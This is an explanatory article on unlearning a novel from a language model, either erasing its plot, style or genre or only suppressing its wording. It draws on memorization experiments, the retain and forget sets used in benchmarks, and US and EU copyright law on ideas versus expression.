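# Concept unlearning and verbatim unlearning: erasing an author, plot or genre from a language model compared with suppressing a work's wording

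## What a language model keeps from a book, and what "unlearning" can mean

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained machine-learning model so that something it learned no longer affects its output. Researchers first worked on it for personal data. It has also been proposed for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for cases where an author or publisher asks a developer to remove a novel from a model already in use.

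That request can mean two things. In *verbatim unlearning*, the developer changes the model so that it no longer reproduces particular passages, while it keeps its knowledge of the work. The resulting model can discuss the novel, name its characters and summarise its plot, but it cannot recite the pages. In *concept unlearning*, the developer changes the model so that it no longer knows or can produce a subject, which may be a plot, a character, an author's style or a whole genre. A model that had lost the novel in this sense would behave as if it had never met the book, and a question about the hero would get no better answer than a question about a stranger. ("Knowledge" is shorthand here. A model knows a plot if it reliably gives correct answers about it or can use it in new text.)

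### Tokens, weights and memorized passages

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the model computes again. The numbers that determine those probabilities are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. In training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts after the main training. Most attempts to make a finished language model unlearn something are forms of fine-tuning.

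No file of the novel sits in the weights. But the weights can make the novel's sentences so probable that the difference hardly matters. The probability that a model continues a prompt of *a* tokens with one exact run of *j* further tokens is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

The probability of a run of tokens is the product of the tokens' individual probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the run gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model produces the whole run only about once in 200 tries. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorized text from 200 books. At successive points in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce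 exactly the next 50. They counted the run as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. To check that luck could not produce such values, they also tested a novel published after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of its passages had a probability as high as a ten-trillionth of 1%.

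*Memorization* means that a model's weights store a piece of training text in recoverable form, and *extraction* means getting the model to output that text. Successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the text wasn't memorized, since a longer or different prompt may succeed.

Most of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, was the major exception. Memorized runs covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and 43% of the novel lay in runs that the model would reproduce at least half the time. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and then its own output to continue from, the model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4% in every model.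 Meta had trained its Llama models on a collection that contained both novels, so knowing that a book was in the training data is not enough to tell whether a model has any of its wording to unlearn.

### Copies teach wording, varied texts teach facts

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab illustrate recitation with the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel. Given the sentence up to "perfectly normal", most models with around seven billion weights continue with J. K. Rowling's next words, "thank you very much". A model can also show knowledge of the book without reciting it. Asked who the Dursleys are, it may reply that they are Harry's aunt and uncle and cannot bear anything magical, in sentences that need not appear in the book.

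Models often produce both kinds of output together. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four commercial models from 2025 each produced thousands of words of the same novel in near-verbatim form, following the source closely but with small changes of wording. The longest unbroken block ran to 9,070 words. Much of the remaining output reused plot elements, themes and character names from the book in question without copying its text.

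Researchers use several names for this contrast. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), which presents a method for making a model stop reciting the Harry Potter books while it can still answer questions about the character, distinguishes verbatim from semantic memorization. Others call the semantic kind "factual" or "non-verbatim". *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) adds stylistic memorization, in which a model writes new content but repeats the surface habits of a training text (its formatting, its favorite words and phrases). A request to unlearn an author's style is aimed at something like this.

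Language models memorize exact wording mainly through repetition. The best controlled evidence comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text where they had planted passages a known number of times, from zero to 256. In their 8-billion-weight model, four copies of a passage were enough to raise its probability measurably, but the model began to reproduce passages exactly only at sixteen copies. Memorization was weaker when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus five times as large.

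More surprisingly, they found that a book's popularity had little or no effect on memorization. They planted passages from much-downloaded and little-downloaded Project Gutenberg books equally often, expecting the models to memorize the famous ones better because other web pages discuss them. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference and the larger one only a slight one. These models are far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so the finding may not carry over in full. It suggests that models memorize best-sellers more because the web holds more copies and quotations of them than because people discuss them. The book study also supports this explanation. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete a few passages of a Ta-Nehisi Coates book in the test set. These passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a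 Barack Obama speech.

Language models seem to learn facts better from varied documents than from repetition of the same text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues invented a set of events and described each one both in a bare fact sheet and in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. Models trained on the fact sheets soon memorized them almost completely, but improved less on multiple-choice questions about the events than models trained on the varied documents. The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer fact sheets, so the models saw each one many more times. Scores also rose on questions about events the models had never read about, so some of the gain came from learning the general style of the documents.

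O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) support the same reading with a tighter experiment in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They fine-tuned small models on invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated the fact in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples. They marked the answers to new questions twice, strictly for the right conclusion and leniently for any mention of the relevant fact. After the repetitive training, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict one, because the models' answers often mentioned the fact without reaching the right conclusion, for example that a Zorvathine flask would fail to hold liquid nitrogen. Varied training cut the gap to 3 or 4 points, while more rounds of the fixed statement brought no consistent improvement.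 Wei and colleagues saw something similar in full-scale training. At high numbers of repetitions, someone who knew only a person's name could recover more of that person's biography from a model trained on paraphrases than from one trained on exact copies.

A model can learn the wording of a well-known novel from the many copies of its text, while reviews, study guides, encyclopedia articles, fan wikis and forum arguments restate the plot in hundreds of ways. Erasing the plot requires dealing with what the model learned from these retellings, which isn't necessary just to stop it from reciting the novel. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), which describes an early experiment on erasing the series from a model, reports that what still leaked afterwards was "wikipedia-level knowledge", probably from texts other than the novels.

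A model's memory of a book's wording can overlap with its other knowledge, though. When the Stanford AI Lab team changed the Dursley sentence to "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one, Privet Drive", the model still produced the memorized continuation, as it did for a version with the Weasleys. The team traced the computation inside the model and found that the word "thank" depended on features of the name "Dursley", such as its link to other Harry Potter characters, whereas "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", as it would in any English sentence. The recitation therefore depends partly on what the model knows about the series and partly on its ordinary command of English. This is a reason to doubt that a developer can remove the wording without changing anything else, even if the wording is the smaller target.

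### What counts as forgotten

For either kind of unlearning, a developer has to specify two sets of examples. The *forget set* contains the texts or questions whose effect the model should unlearn, and the *retain set* contains those on which it should behave as before. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning methods, has a version built on Harry Potter, with the text of the novels as the forget set and material from a fan wiki about them as the retain set. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes this split as a test of unlearning specific wording while keeping related knowledge.

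The benchmark scores wording and knowledge separately. One score measures how far the model reproduces the forget text word for word. The other, as *EvoMU* (2026) describes it, measures whether the model still expresses the underlying facts in any words. GPT-4 wrote the knowledge questions from excerpts, with instructions that common knowledge alone should not be enough to answer them and that each answer should be a short phrase copied from the excerpt. Lower is better for both scores on the forget set. This shows how easily the two aims are conflated, since a developer who wants verbatim unlearning would be satisfied if the wording score fell and the knowledge score stayed the same.

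The usual standard for how low a score should go is the *retrained model*, which is trained afresh without the forget set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses D for the dataset the original model learned from. The forget set is a part of D, and the retrained model learns only from the rest. Unlearning succeeds to the degree that the altered model behaves like the retrained one. Exact unlearning is stricter. Because training involves chance, retraining can produce different models, and the unlearning procedure must produce models with the same distribution.

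Such a comparison is useful even for plain recitation. The Stanford AI Lab researchers found that a model continued a list of medical abbreviations word for word, although the sequence occurred only once in its training data. An earlier saved version of the model, from before training had reached that text, produced the same continuation, so the model had not memorized it from that single occurrence. It was filling in a formula that any similar list would have taught it. The risk of mistaking such predictions for memorization mostly disappears with 50 tokens of a novelist's prose, as the tests on unseen books indicate, but it remains with stock phrases and boilerplate.

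Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive to be a remedy, and outsiders rarely have the training data to attempt it. It is also an imperfect standard, because a retrained model can still learn about the novel from other texts in its training data. In practice, developers mostly use other methods. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal from suppression. *Removal* produces a model that the given training data did not influence, which strictly means retraining without them. *Suppression* makes certain outputs unlikely, regardless of what the weights still hold. A developer can suppress outputs by fine-tuning the model, or by leaving it unchanged and filtering its output.

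The gap between the two is measurable. O'Neill and colleagues taught their models twenty facts in a row and then tested them again on the earlier ones. In 54 cases from the repetitive training, the model failed every question about a fact it had once learned, but the statement of that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. This forgetting was accidental, but the same caution applies to deliberate unlearning, because a model that fails every question may still store much of the text. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a refusal to answer does not by itself establish removal either.

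The word "unlearning" covers all of this because its use has spread. In 2015 Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, used it for deleting training data from systems such as recommendation engines and malware detectors, so that they would run "as if the data had never existed". Privacy was a leading motive. A European court had recently recognised a right to be forgotten, and Google had taken down 171,183 links by October 2014. Retraining was the obvious method, but it took over a day for one malware detector, while their shortcut took less than a second. Privacy laws sustained interest in the subject, and *Machine Unlearning* (2019) cites laws in the European Union, California and Canada. A classifier only gives answers such as "cat" or "dog", even after it forgets a photograph, but generative language models can write almost anything, and people began to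 ask for control over what they wrote. By 2024 the list of things to unlearn had grown to include copyrighted books, toxic text and dangerous capabilities. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, separates "example unlearning", where the texts to forget are known, from "concept" or "knowledge" unlearning, where nobody can list them all.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained model as the test, and would call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. On that usage, a developer who fine-tunes a model until it stops reciting a novel has suppressed the novel's wording, not unlearned it. The broad usage is probably too well established to reverse, and Qiu and colleagues define the goal for language models without the retrained model because they consider it generally out of reach. But Yoon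 and colleagues have a point about evidence. Researchers who use one name for different goals borrow each other's tests, and then treat low overlap with the original text as proof of deletion when it shows only that the model did not output the text under the prompts they tried.

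## Turning a removal request into a target: passage, whole text, plot, style or genre

Before a developer can act on a request to remove a book from a model, someone must turn the request into a forget set. For the first Harry Potter novel, the target might be a single 380-word passage, the full text, the plot and characters, J. K. Rowling's style, or the whole genre of boarding-school fantasy. As the target widens, a program is less able to decide what belongs to it, more texts besides the novel contain the same material, and a model retrained without the novel would lose less of that material.

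| Target | Can a program decide what belongs to it? | Which other texts supply it? | What would a model retrained without the novel still have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 380-word passage | Yes, once someone has said how exact a match must be | Quotations, excerpts, pirated copies | The events of the passage, and any famous lines |
| The full text | Yes, after rulings on other editions and translations | Other editions, pirated copies, translations | The story, and scattered much-quoted sentences |
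| Plot and characters | In part: it can find names but will miss paraphrases | Sequels, reviews, study guides, fan wikis, fan fiction | The main events and characters, fewer of the small details |
| The author's style | No: it can score resemblance, but a person must set the cut-off | The author's other books, imitations, parodies | Nearly all of it, from the six later novels |
| The genre | No: readers themselves disagree about its borders | Thousands of other books | Practically all of it |

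A 380-word passage is roughly 500 tokens long, so it contains about 450 overlapping runs of 50 tokens, and a program can search a training set for every one of them. This method can't find a plot, because a search for "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" would miss a paragraph that describes an orphan learning on his eleventh birthday that he is a wizard without using either name, and it would return a news item about queues at the theme park. Style has no list of words to search for. A classifier could score every document in the training set for its resemblance to Rowling's prose, but somebody would have to choose the score above which a document counts as a match, and the removal request doesn't specify one.

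### Data, inferences and concepts

Bogen and colleagues sort the things that people ask developers to unlearn into three kinds. *Observed information* is data that the developer explicitly gave the model in training. It can be a whole document, a set of documents, or only the digits in a sentence that gives Susan's phone number. *Latent information* appears in no training text, but the trained model can derive it from patterns it has learned. If one text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may derive that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. *Higher-order concepts* combine the two into a coherent abstraction, a body of knowledge or a skill. Examples include Spider-Man, Marie Curie, basketball and Cubism. Bogen and colleagues say the line between a complicated inference and a concept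 is somewhat arbitrary, and they don't try to draw it.

They argue that removal reaches only observed information. A developer can find and delete a document in a training set, as in a database, but nobody can find and cut out its share of the trained weights, because training has mixed the effects of all the documents together. Strict removal therefore means retraining without the document. Retraining may well change some of the model's inferences too, but the developer cannot promise which ones will disappear, because researchers do not fully understand how latent information arises from observed information. For inferences and concepts, developers can therefore only use suppression, which offers no guarantee either.

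On this scheme, the passage and the full text are observed information. Style and genre are higher-order concepts, which consist of regularities across many sentences. A developer can delete every sentence Rowling published, but the data contains no separate entry for her style. The plot falls in between because the novel states many of its events outright, but a model's information about the plot also comes from retellings and from conclusions that no text states.

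### How clean is the edge of a text?

The narrow target is appealing partly because a text seems to have clearer boundaries than a concept. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by retraining models. They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the documents for which it produced the next 25 exactly. Their 1.6-billion-weight model did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted every occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the training text and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

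Near-duplicates are most of the explanation. Liu and colleagues count a sequence as present in a dataset if the two share at least *n* consecutive tokens. With *n* set to 50, the length of the whole sequence, the filter deletes only perfect copies, so a copy with one altered comma stays in. With *n* set to 5, it deletes any stretch of text that shares five consecutive tokens with a target. A model retrained after the five-token filter completed only about 1% of the sequences, mainly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But that filter removed 31% of the training text, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. Much of that loss comes from filtering so many sequences at once, and filtering for a single passage would remove far less. The developer would still have to weigh missing some copies against deleting unrelated text that happens to share a phrase such as "at the end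 of the" with the passage.

The 40% figure is a poor forecast for novels, because most of the examples that Liu and colleagues print are templates: pages on the phases of the moon, surname histories, automatic citations. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, many of the memorized texts were also software licenses and boilerplate. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model composing the missing words by itself; for every surviving sequence that they traced, the training text still contained a near copy. A model would not reproduce a page of Rowling's prose without such a copy. However, one surviving sequence was a standard definition of dyslexia, which is ordinary prose that many websites repeat. The best-known lines of a novel are repeated in much the same way, so a model might still reproduce them after the novel itself is removed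 from the training text.

A second experiment by the same researchers helps to distinguish harmless remnants of a text from those that let a model reproduce it. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a text of about 1,000 characters, such as part of a recent *New York Times* article, that the models almost certainly had not seen. No version shared a run of *n* tokens with the original. The models mostly failed to reassemble the text from short overlapping chunks surrounded by random tokens. But when the researchers instead replaced tokens at random throughout the text, even a model with half a billion weights recovered it word for word, although about half of the tokens it had seen were noise. The chunks resemble scattered quotations, and the noisy versions resemble pirated copies full of scanning errors, so a developer who wants to remove a passage should probably worry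 more about the bad copies. However, the researchers designed the experiment to get models to reproduce the text, and few passages exist online in hundreds of differently damaged versions.

A filter of this kind would also leave the French edition of the novel in the training set, because it shares almost no run of tokens with the English edition apart from names. A model retrained on the remaining data could recount the plot in full detail. It could also translate the French into English prose that follows the original closely, though seldom word for word. The developer has to decide whether the request covers the translation.

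The boundary of a text is less clear than it looks, but a developer can define it with a few explicit rules about match length, editions and languages. A program can then apply those rules to any amount of text.

### Unique and shared knowledge

A novel contains facts as well as wording, and the facts do not stay inside it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), who built an unlearning benchmark called DUSK, describe the situation with two sets. Let *K_f* be the knowledge contained in the forget set and *K_r* the knowledge contained in the retain set. Then the knowledge in the forget set has two parts:

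$$K_f = (K_f \setminus K_r)\;\cup\;(K_f \cap K_r)$$

The first part, $K_f \setminus K_r$, is *unique knowledge*, which only the forget set supports and which the model may lose. The second, $K_f \cap K_r$, is *shared knowledge*, which other texts also support and which the model should keep. Jeung and colleagues give the example of a newspaper report that a 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday, an event Wikipedia describes in other words. If the newspaper asks for its article to be removed, the model should lose the article's phrasing but keep the fact that the earthquake happened. They point out that earlier work often assumed there was no shared knowledge.

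For a famous novel it is far from empty. Fan wikis record the adventures of Harry Potter in minute detail, so the unique part of *K_f* may be tiny, while for an obscure novel with three reviews it would be almost all of *K_f*. The Harry Potter version of *MUSE* has this problem because its retain set includes a fan wiki. Where the wiki also answers a question about the novels, a developer would have to both keep and erase the same fact.

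The two sets also help distinguish three outcomes. Verbatim unlearning should remove the novel's wording and leave all of *K_f* in place. Retraining without the text removes both the wording and the unique knowledge, because nothing else taught the model those facts. Concept unlearning must also remove the shared knowledge and any facts about the subject that the novel never contained. The forget material in *Who's Harry Potter?*, for example, did not cover the merchandise or the theme park, which may explain the leaks mentioned earlier. A model retrained without the novel is therefore an awkward standard for both kinds of unlearning, because it lacks unique knowledge that verbatim unlearning should preserve and retains other knowledge that concept unlearning should remove.

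*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) offers some of the few measurements, based on real retraining, of what such a model would know. Ghosal and colleagues trained one-billion-weight models on Wikipedia, about six million articles, with and without certain target articles. They then asked fill-in-the-blank questions, and counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average plausible wrong answer. Facts that appeared in several articles survived the loss of one, but some facts that had appeared only in a deleted article also survived. Ghosal and colleagues call these *inferred facts*, since the model could apparently work them out from shared knowledge or from a closely related article, much as a reader can guess a politician's nationality from the office she held. They are an experimental case of the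 latent information in the Philadelphia example. A model trained on a hundred school stories can likewise guess a fair amount about one left out of its training, so compiling $K_f \setminus K_r$ by checking which documents state a fact overestimates what removal will take away.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran the comparison on Harry Potter. They trained one model on 3.8 billion tokens made up of general web text and all seven novels, and another on the web text alone. The model trained without the novels did worse on 200 fill-in-the-blank prompts about the series, so the novels contained useful information that was missing from this web sample. But the sample was small by current standards. A commercial model is trained on far more reviews, wikis and fan fiction, so removing the novels from its training data would probably affect its knowledge of the plot much less.

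### Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and the deletion of examples

Deleting a text may not remove a concept, and deleting enough to remove the concept can take out far too much else. Bogen and colleagues illustrate both errors with a request to make an image generator forget Spider-Man. The developer might delete every copyrighted picture of the character that it can identify and retrain. This would be *under-inclusive*, because the training set would still contain snapshots of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. Or the developer might delete everything related to comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form. That might well work, but it would be *over-inclusive*, because the model would also lose a great deal that the request didn't cover. There is no obvious stopping point between the two. The same problem arises with the novel, where the developer could delete only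 the book itself or go as far as deleting everything about wizards, owls and boarding schools.

Characters cause this trouble because training data contains no master copy of a character to search for. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) notes that a copyrighted character behaves computationally more like a general concept than like a memorized text, since it appears in many poses, sizes and variations.

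CommonCanvas, a family of image generators, is a real example of the under-inclusive error. Its developers wanted to avoid copyright problems from the start. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that they trained it on roughly 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which let people reuse a work on stated terms, and that it was competitive with a well-known model, Stable Diffusion 2. In effect, CommonCanvas is already the retrained model that a rights holder might demand, because it never learned from unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. Yet when Bogen and colleagues typed in "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a recognizable Mickey Mouse. The training set included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World, and the character appears in some of them.

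Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, repeated the test with the largest CommonCanvas model and also got recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob SquarePants, the last with yellow skin, two front teeth and a necktie. They used different random seeds and settings for different pictures, so the results show that the model can produce such images but give little indication of how often it would.

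CommonCanvas could produce Mickey Mouse because he appeared in its training photographs, so the case does not show that a model can invent a character missing from its training data. Most of the photographs came without usable captions, so the developers generated captions with another model, which may have supplied some of the link between the name and the face. The case does show that filtering by license is different from filtering by concept. Similarly, a language model whose developer has deleted every copy of a novel can still learn about it from reviews and fan fiction.

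### Retraining without what?

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the problem a precise form. Let *D* be the training data, *A* the training procedure and *S* the forget set, and let *S*^full be all the examples in *D* that express the concept behind *S*. There are then two different models that a developer might try to match:

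$$A(D \setminus S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

Triantafillou and colleagues call the first goal "untraining" and would keep the word "unlearning" for the second, which corresponds to concept unlearning. In their example, a model recognizes shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles, because the remaining data contain many other circles, but it fails on the star, because other stars are rare. After unlearning, it fails on all circles and all stars. The two goals coincide only if the forget set contains every example of the concept.

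They also observe that when *S* is only a part of *S*^full, it does not determine which concept the developer means. The novel's text, for example, is a fair sample of the Harry Potter series, of Rowling's style, of boarding-school fantasy and of British children's fiction, so giving it to an unlearning algorithm does not specify how far the algorithm should generalize. The text may not be the best sample, either. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), a forget set of machine-written textbook chapters about Harry Potter erased the series more successfully than excerpts from the novels did.

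*Revisiting the Past* (2025) sums up the usual request for concept unlearning as "I do not want my model to generate content related to X", and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "related to" X. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where the forget and retain sets overlap, contains 50 questions that combine Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as what the One Ring and the Elder Wand have in common. *BLUR* notes that it is unclear how a model should answer these if its developer used only text about Harry Potter for the unlearning. The benchmark opts for an answer that is right about Tolkien and leaves out Rowling, which is a sensible choice but not one that follows from the forget set.

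Even if everyone agreed on *S*^full, retraining would still be an imperfect standard because training is partly random. If a retrained model fails to describe a character, the cause may be the missing texts or random variation in that training run.

Yoon and colleagues would keep the retrained model as the standard. They answer the complaint that retraining is too expensive by separating the definition of a goal from the means of reaching it. A developer who cannot retrain should either justify a substitute for comparison or describe the work as serving a different goal, such as non-disclosure. This answer works well for a passage or a full text, where it is clear what the retrained model would have read. It does not help much for a style or a genre, where the main obstacle is knowing which books to leave out, and unlimited computing power would not remove it.

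Alkhatib and colleagues, by contrast, define unlearning without comparing the model to a retrained one. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about that person over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal them. In their definition, a program grades each output as passing or failing, where passing might mean answering a question about the plot correctly. At least a share $1-\alpha$ of outputs must pass on material the model should keep, and at least a share $\beta$ must fail on material it should forget. The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and certifies them on a sample of prompts.

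This measures what most people who make such requests care about, and it works for a model like CommonCanvas, where there is nothing left to delete. It also has drawbacks. The guarantee holds only if real prompts resemble the sample, and an attacker can make sure they don't, although Alkhatib and colleagues think statisticians have methods to limit the damage. Somebody must also write the grader. This is easy for the 380-word passage, because a program can count how many tokens in a row match the original. Grading the plot takes a list of questions and some judgment about paraphrase. For Rowling's style or boarding-school fantasy, the grader would have to decide where the style or genre ends, the same decision nobody could make about the training data.

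## What copyright, privacy and safety each require to be removed

Copyright is the usual reason for asking a developer to remove a book from a model. An author who sues over a novel has to show that the defendant took something the author owns, so courts have been deciding for about a century how far ownership extends beyond the words on the page. Privacy and safety are the other common reasons for unlearning, and they require different things to be removed.

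### What an author owns in a story

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes from protection "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Facts are also unprotected, even if a historian spent years finding them. EU law makes the same distinction and protects the parts of a work that are "the author's own intellectual creation".

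The boundary between ideas and expression is hard to find in a story. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Anne Nichols sued over a film that resembled her Broadway hit *Abie's Irish Rose*. In both works a Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, grandchildren arrive and the fathers make peace. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that protection must extend beyond the literal text, or a plagiarist could escape liability by changing some words. But a play can be described in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of its incidents, and at some point the description contains only ideas. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can," Hand wrote. Nichols lost because the two works shared little more than this outline and some stock characters.

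Any novelist may use the idea of an orphan who learns that he is a wizard and goes to a school for magic, but a scene-by-scene account of how Harry Potter reaches the Sorcerer's Stone stays close to J. K. Rowling's expression. Rowling's publisher has also relied on the rule that anyone may use an idea. In 2011 a New York court dismissed a claim that *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* copied *Willy the Wizard*, an earlier children's book whose hero also enters a wizards' contest.

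Courts also deny copyright protection to *scènes à faire*, the incidents, characters and settings that are standard for a subject. In a 1980 case about the airship Hindenburg, a US appeals court counted a German beer hall scene among them. Boarding-school fiction presumably has its own, such as the journey to school and the strict teacher.

Once a court has set these elements aside, it asks whether the second work is *substantially similar* to the first in its protected expression. American appeals courts frame the test differently, but most versions depend partly on how an ordinary reader would respond. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody has reduced it to a formula that a program could apply. In a December 2025 ruling on furniture, the EU's Court of Justice said that national courts should look for creative elements of the original that are recognizable in the later work, and that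 a similar overall impression is not enough.

For the possible targets of an unlearning request, the rules give roughly these answers:

| Part of the novel | Protected in the United States? | Protected in the European Union? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, even with small changes | Yes, even with small changes |
| Detailed plot | Yes, if the sequence of incidents is specific enough | Often, under the case law of member states |
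| Distinctive character | Yes, if the author has developed it enough | Yes in Germany, for example, on a similar condition |
| Style | Not in itself | Not in itself, though some scholars would count stylistic choices |
| Genre | No | No |

Neither EU nor US copyright law sets a minimum number of words, so a developer cannot look up how long a match to suppress. In 2009 the EU court held that copyright can protect an extract of only eleven words. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against the magazine *The Nation*, which had printed 300 to 400 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of about 200,000 words. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that near-verbatim copies also infringe, so verbatim unlearning has to cover them too if it is to serve copyright.

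Germany's Federal Court of Justice has applied copyright to more than a work's wording. In 1999 it held that a sequel to *Doctor Zhivago* infringed the novel by using its characters and parts of its plot. In 2013 it accepted that copyright can protect Pippi Longstocking apart from the text of the books, but found that a supermarket's costume advertisement did not infringe because it borrowed only a few of her outward features. An American appeals court set similar conditions in 2015, when it held that the Batmobile counts as a character. To be protected, a character needs consistent, recognizable traits and something especially distinctive. Dumbledore would probably pass that test, but an old wizard with nothing more distinctive than a long beard would not.

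### Style and genre

The US Copyright Office accepted that copyright does not protect style as such in a report on AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. But it argued that imitating style can weigh against a developer who claims *fair use*, the American defense for certain unlicensed uses of a work. It was concerned that a model could flood the market with works of the same kind. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels went on sale, for example, people would buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model was trained on.

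Lemley and Cooper reject this "market dilution" theory as contrary to existing case law. Lemley has represented AI developers, including Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Even if the Office is right, its theory concerns whether the training was lawful, and a novelist still would not own a style or the romance genre.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, read EU law more broadly. They argue that infringement can extend to plot, character, narrative voice and other stylistic choices, even without verbatim copying. They therefore consider tests of overlapping wording inadequate, and have built an automated judge that compares texts on these features and checks for defenses such as parody. They say that lawyers would have to validate the link between its scores and actual infringement.

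This argument is more convincing for a particular work than for an author. A later novel might take so many specific choices from one book (the narrator's position, the order of revelations, recurring images) that a court would recognize that book's creative elements in it. An author's general style isn't a work, so if Rowling asked for hers to be erased from a model, she would be asking for more than she could demand of a human imitator.

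### Why wording is easier to defend as a target

American courts that have considered the argument have rejected the idea that a model infringes copyright merely by having learned from a book. Some plaintiffs have claimed that a model, or everything it writes, is an unlawful adaptation of the books in its training data. Lemley and Cooper list rulings against such claims from 2023 to May 2026, and the judge in the authors' suit against Meta called one version "nonsensical". Two federal trial judges also held in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, though the judge in the Meta case stressed that the authors had offered little evidence of harm to their market. Plaintiffs therefore do best to point to protected expression in the model's output, most clearly a recited page.

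A program can check for recitation, but not for substantial similarity. Training a model to avoid such similarity is difficult, as Bogen and colleagues explain, because a color scheme may be a problem if it comes from one picture and harmless if it comes from another. Stopping a model from imitating one drawing of Mickey Mouse may not stop it from imitating another, and broader suppression could also remove other cartoon mice that Disney does not own.

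With a novel, the lawful uses at risk are reviews, study guides, parodies, short summaries and plain answers to questions. In 2008 a New York judge blocked publication of the *Harry Potter Lexicon*, an unofficial A-to-Z guide to the series, largely because it copied more of Rowling's wording than a reference work needed. But the judge recognized the value of such guides and did not give authors a general right to stop them. The revised version published in 2009 was close to what verbatim unlearning aims for, since readers could still look up the characters and spells.

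The parties to one copyright case have also agreed on the narrow target of suppressing a work's wording. In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues, against both the output of lyrics and their use in training. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement on the outputs. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate any failures the publishers reported. The agreement does not require Anthropic to remove Claude's knowledge of what the songs are about. It left the dispute over training open, and in March 2025 the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the suit continued.

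Verbatim unlearning can still block lawful uses. A critic may quote a paragraph, and a parody may need a recognizable line. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a rap group's parody could be fair use even though it copied the opening line of "Oh, Pretty Woman". Bogen and colleagues note that no unlearning method can distinguish a fair use from an unfair one, because fairness depends partly on what the user does with the text. Verbatim unlearning may also suppress wording that anyone is free to copy, such as a standard copyright notice or a verse of the King James Bible quoted in a novel. Losing these uses is much less serious than losing the ability to discuss the book.

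### Infringement without quotation

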